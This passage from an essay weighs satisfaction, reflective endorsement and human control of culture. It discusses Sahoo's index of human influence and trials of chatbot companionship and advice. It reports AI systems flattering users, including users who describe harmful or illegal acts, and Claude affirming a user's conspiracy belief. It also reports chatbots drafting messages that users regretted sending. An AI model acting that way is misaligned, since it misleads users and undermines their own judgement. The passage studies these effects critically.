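Showing that control matters in itself is harder. In Sen's example, Natasha wants to go out, and then someone orders her to. She plausibly loses something, even though she would have made the same choice herself. But Natasha's evening was hers to decide, and no individual has ever had that kind of power over a language or a religion. In a country of 50 million people, losing a one-in-50-million share of influence over the national culture would barely affect anyone's life directly.

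People may still care about belonging to a community that governs itself. To find out, one could ask them to compare two cultures with equally good lives, one that people steer and one that a reliable AI system steers. If they preferred the first after thinking about it, an observer could give human control some weight because the culture's carriers value it. This reason would rest on reflective endorsement, so it would be much weaker in a community whose members didn't care about governing themselves.

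### An index of human influence

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes a way to measure human control of culture. The title refers to a process in which AI displaces people from making, choosing, passing on and contesting culture, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and people can't recognise what has happened. The proposed index is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

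- Production: the share of people's attention that goes to works made by humans.
- Selection: the share of decisions about what reaches the public that people make or can meaningfully override.
- Participation: the share of social time that people spend with each other instead of with AI.
- Diversity: how varied AI output is compared with human output in the same place, with a maximum of 1.

A country that scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 on four equally weighted measures has an index of 0.70. Suppose that people who can't read then start spending time with AI tutors, and the participation score drops from 0.8 to 0.7. The index falls to 0.675 even if all of them learn to read.

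The definition mentions flourishing, but none of the four scores measures it. The Fore would have received full marks for production, selection and participation at the height of the kuru epidemic. Another problem, which Sahoo acknowledges, is that if human culture itself becomes more uniform, equally uniform AI output can still get a diversity score of 1.

The index could be useful as an early warning even though it doesn't measure harm to people's lives. Sahoo wants governments to act before people's values change, since people may not object afterwards. But the warning is useful only if a falling index usually means that people's lives are getting worse, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

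The idea that people can't recognise capture is also hard to test. If they complain about AI-made culture, that looks like evidence of harm, and if they like it, that may look like evidence of harm too deep for them to see. Critics of adaptive preferences raise the same objection. In both cases, it would help if researchers said in advance what evidence would count against their claim. Showing that a culture has shaped people's preferences isn't enough to show capture, because every culture does that.

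Sahoo would let citizens' assemblies set the weights and issue binding instructions to regulators. Members would be drawn by lot, with guaranteed places for minorities. An assembly might knowingly welcome a kind of AI that lowers the index. Sahoo says that governments should respect that decision but keep the means to reverse it later, and calls the conflict "a genuine tension without clean resolution". The conflict is between endorsement and control, and Sahoo's proposal gives priority to endorsement while keeping control as a safeguard.

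### What trials of chatbots have found

AI companions and advisers allow a more concrete test because many people already use them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the researchers registered their questions in advance and paid participants $100 each. Because they were paid, their participation is weak evidence of whether people would choose to use a chatbot this much.

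On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Both changes were about 0.02 points, on scales of 1 to 4 and 0 to 5. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain these changes.

Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are more reliable, though they also showed small differences. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who could discuss whatever they liked, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used the voice versions were slightly less lonely than those who used text, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

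People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk more, so this doesn't show that long conversations cause loneliness. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and most had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about people who treat one as a partner.

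Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came closer to testing companionship itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model's inner workings to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, to varying degrees, and randomly assigned people to these versions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of advice by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, with 2,302 participants in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with a chatbot for 20 minutes, 75% said that they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, participants were asked two weeks later, and 60% had followed advice on severe problems or high-stakes decisions. Neither trial found a discernible lasting benefit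 to well-being.

The advice may still have been sound. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked answers from AI models above the most popular answers on Reddit, overall and for effectiveness and warmth. People also don't accept everything they hear. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from AI if it came with bad reasons.

Flattery is a clearer problem. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that chatbots tended to go along with users, even those who described harmful or illegal behaviour. In related experiments, people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became less willing to make peace. They may have felt better about themselves, but the other person had no say in the conversation.

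### Conversations that people liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

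This standard is close to reflective endorsement and far from Sahoo's index. Sharma and colleagues don't object to deference itself. A patient who follows a trustworthy doctor's orders can be acting on her own values, and so can a user who relies on a chatbot.

A single conversation seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, for example when Claude agreed that a user was the target of a vast conspiracy. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. Claude models rated the conversations. Over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, which isn't a very demanding test on a scale with only four levels.

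Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of favourable ratings than average. That share was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have judged or acted against their own values. Some had sent messages Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

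These low ratings are partly a product of the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign of such cases. Few users rate conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, it makes sense that people who acted against their values often knew it, while people who believed something false did not. Satisfaction scores are therefore likely to miss false beliefs, even though they can detect when people acted against their values.

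The ratings matter for culture because companies use people's preferences to train AI. Human hosts therefore still help to select what chatbots say, but they may select for what pleases them in the moment. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit responses that take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers the model ranked highest did little to change how common these responses were.

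### Where the verdicts differ

Four imaginary cases show how satisfaction, endorsement and control can come apart. The last column follows Sahoo in counting a shift from people to machines as a loss:

| Case | Satisfaction | Reflective endorsement | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lonely man enjoys talking to an AI companion every day and knows what it is | Good | Good, unless he has settled for it because he has no one else | Bad |
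| A woman is delighted when a chatbot confirms her false belief in a conspiracy | Good at first | Bad | Bad |
| A man sends a break-up message that a chatbot wrote, then regrets it | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| A woman checks a chatbot's career advice, follows it and is no happier | Neutral | Good, if it fits her aims | Bad if the chatbot replaced a human mentor |

Endorsement seems to be the most sensible standard for these individuals. By that standard, the false belief is bad even though the person who holds it is satisfied, and the career advice is acceptable even though a strict count of human influence would treat it as a loss. The lonely man is the hardest case. The companion is probably good for him if he would still choose it after making a few friends. If he would drop it, it may be better than nothing but worse than human company, and a survey of satisfied users would not reveal this.

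Endorsement can't replace control as easily when a whole culture changes. One person's AI companion hardly affects anyone else, but if most people in a town had one, those who wanted human company might find fewer people to spend time with. Each user could be content with his companion and still dislike what the town had become. The trials so far can't detect this, because they assigned individuals to chatbots for a few weeks while the people around them lived as before. Researchers would have to assign whole schools or villages, as in the Bangladeshi trial of delayed marriage, and follow the users and their neighbours for years.
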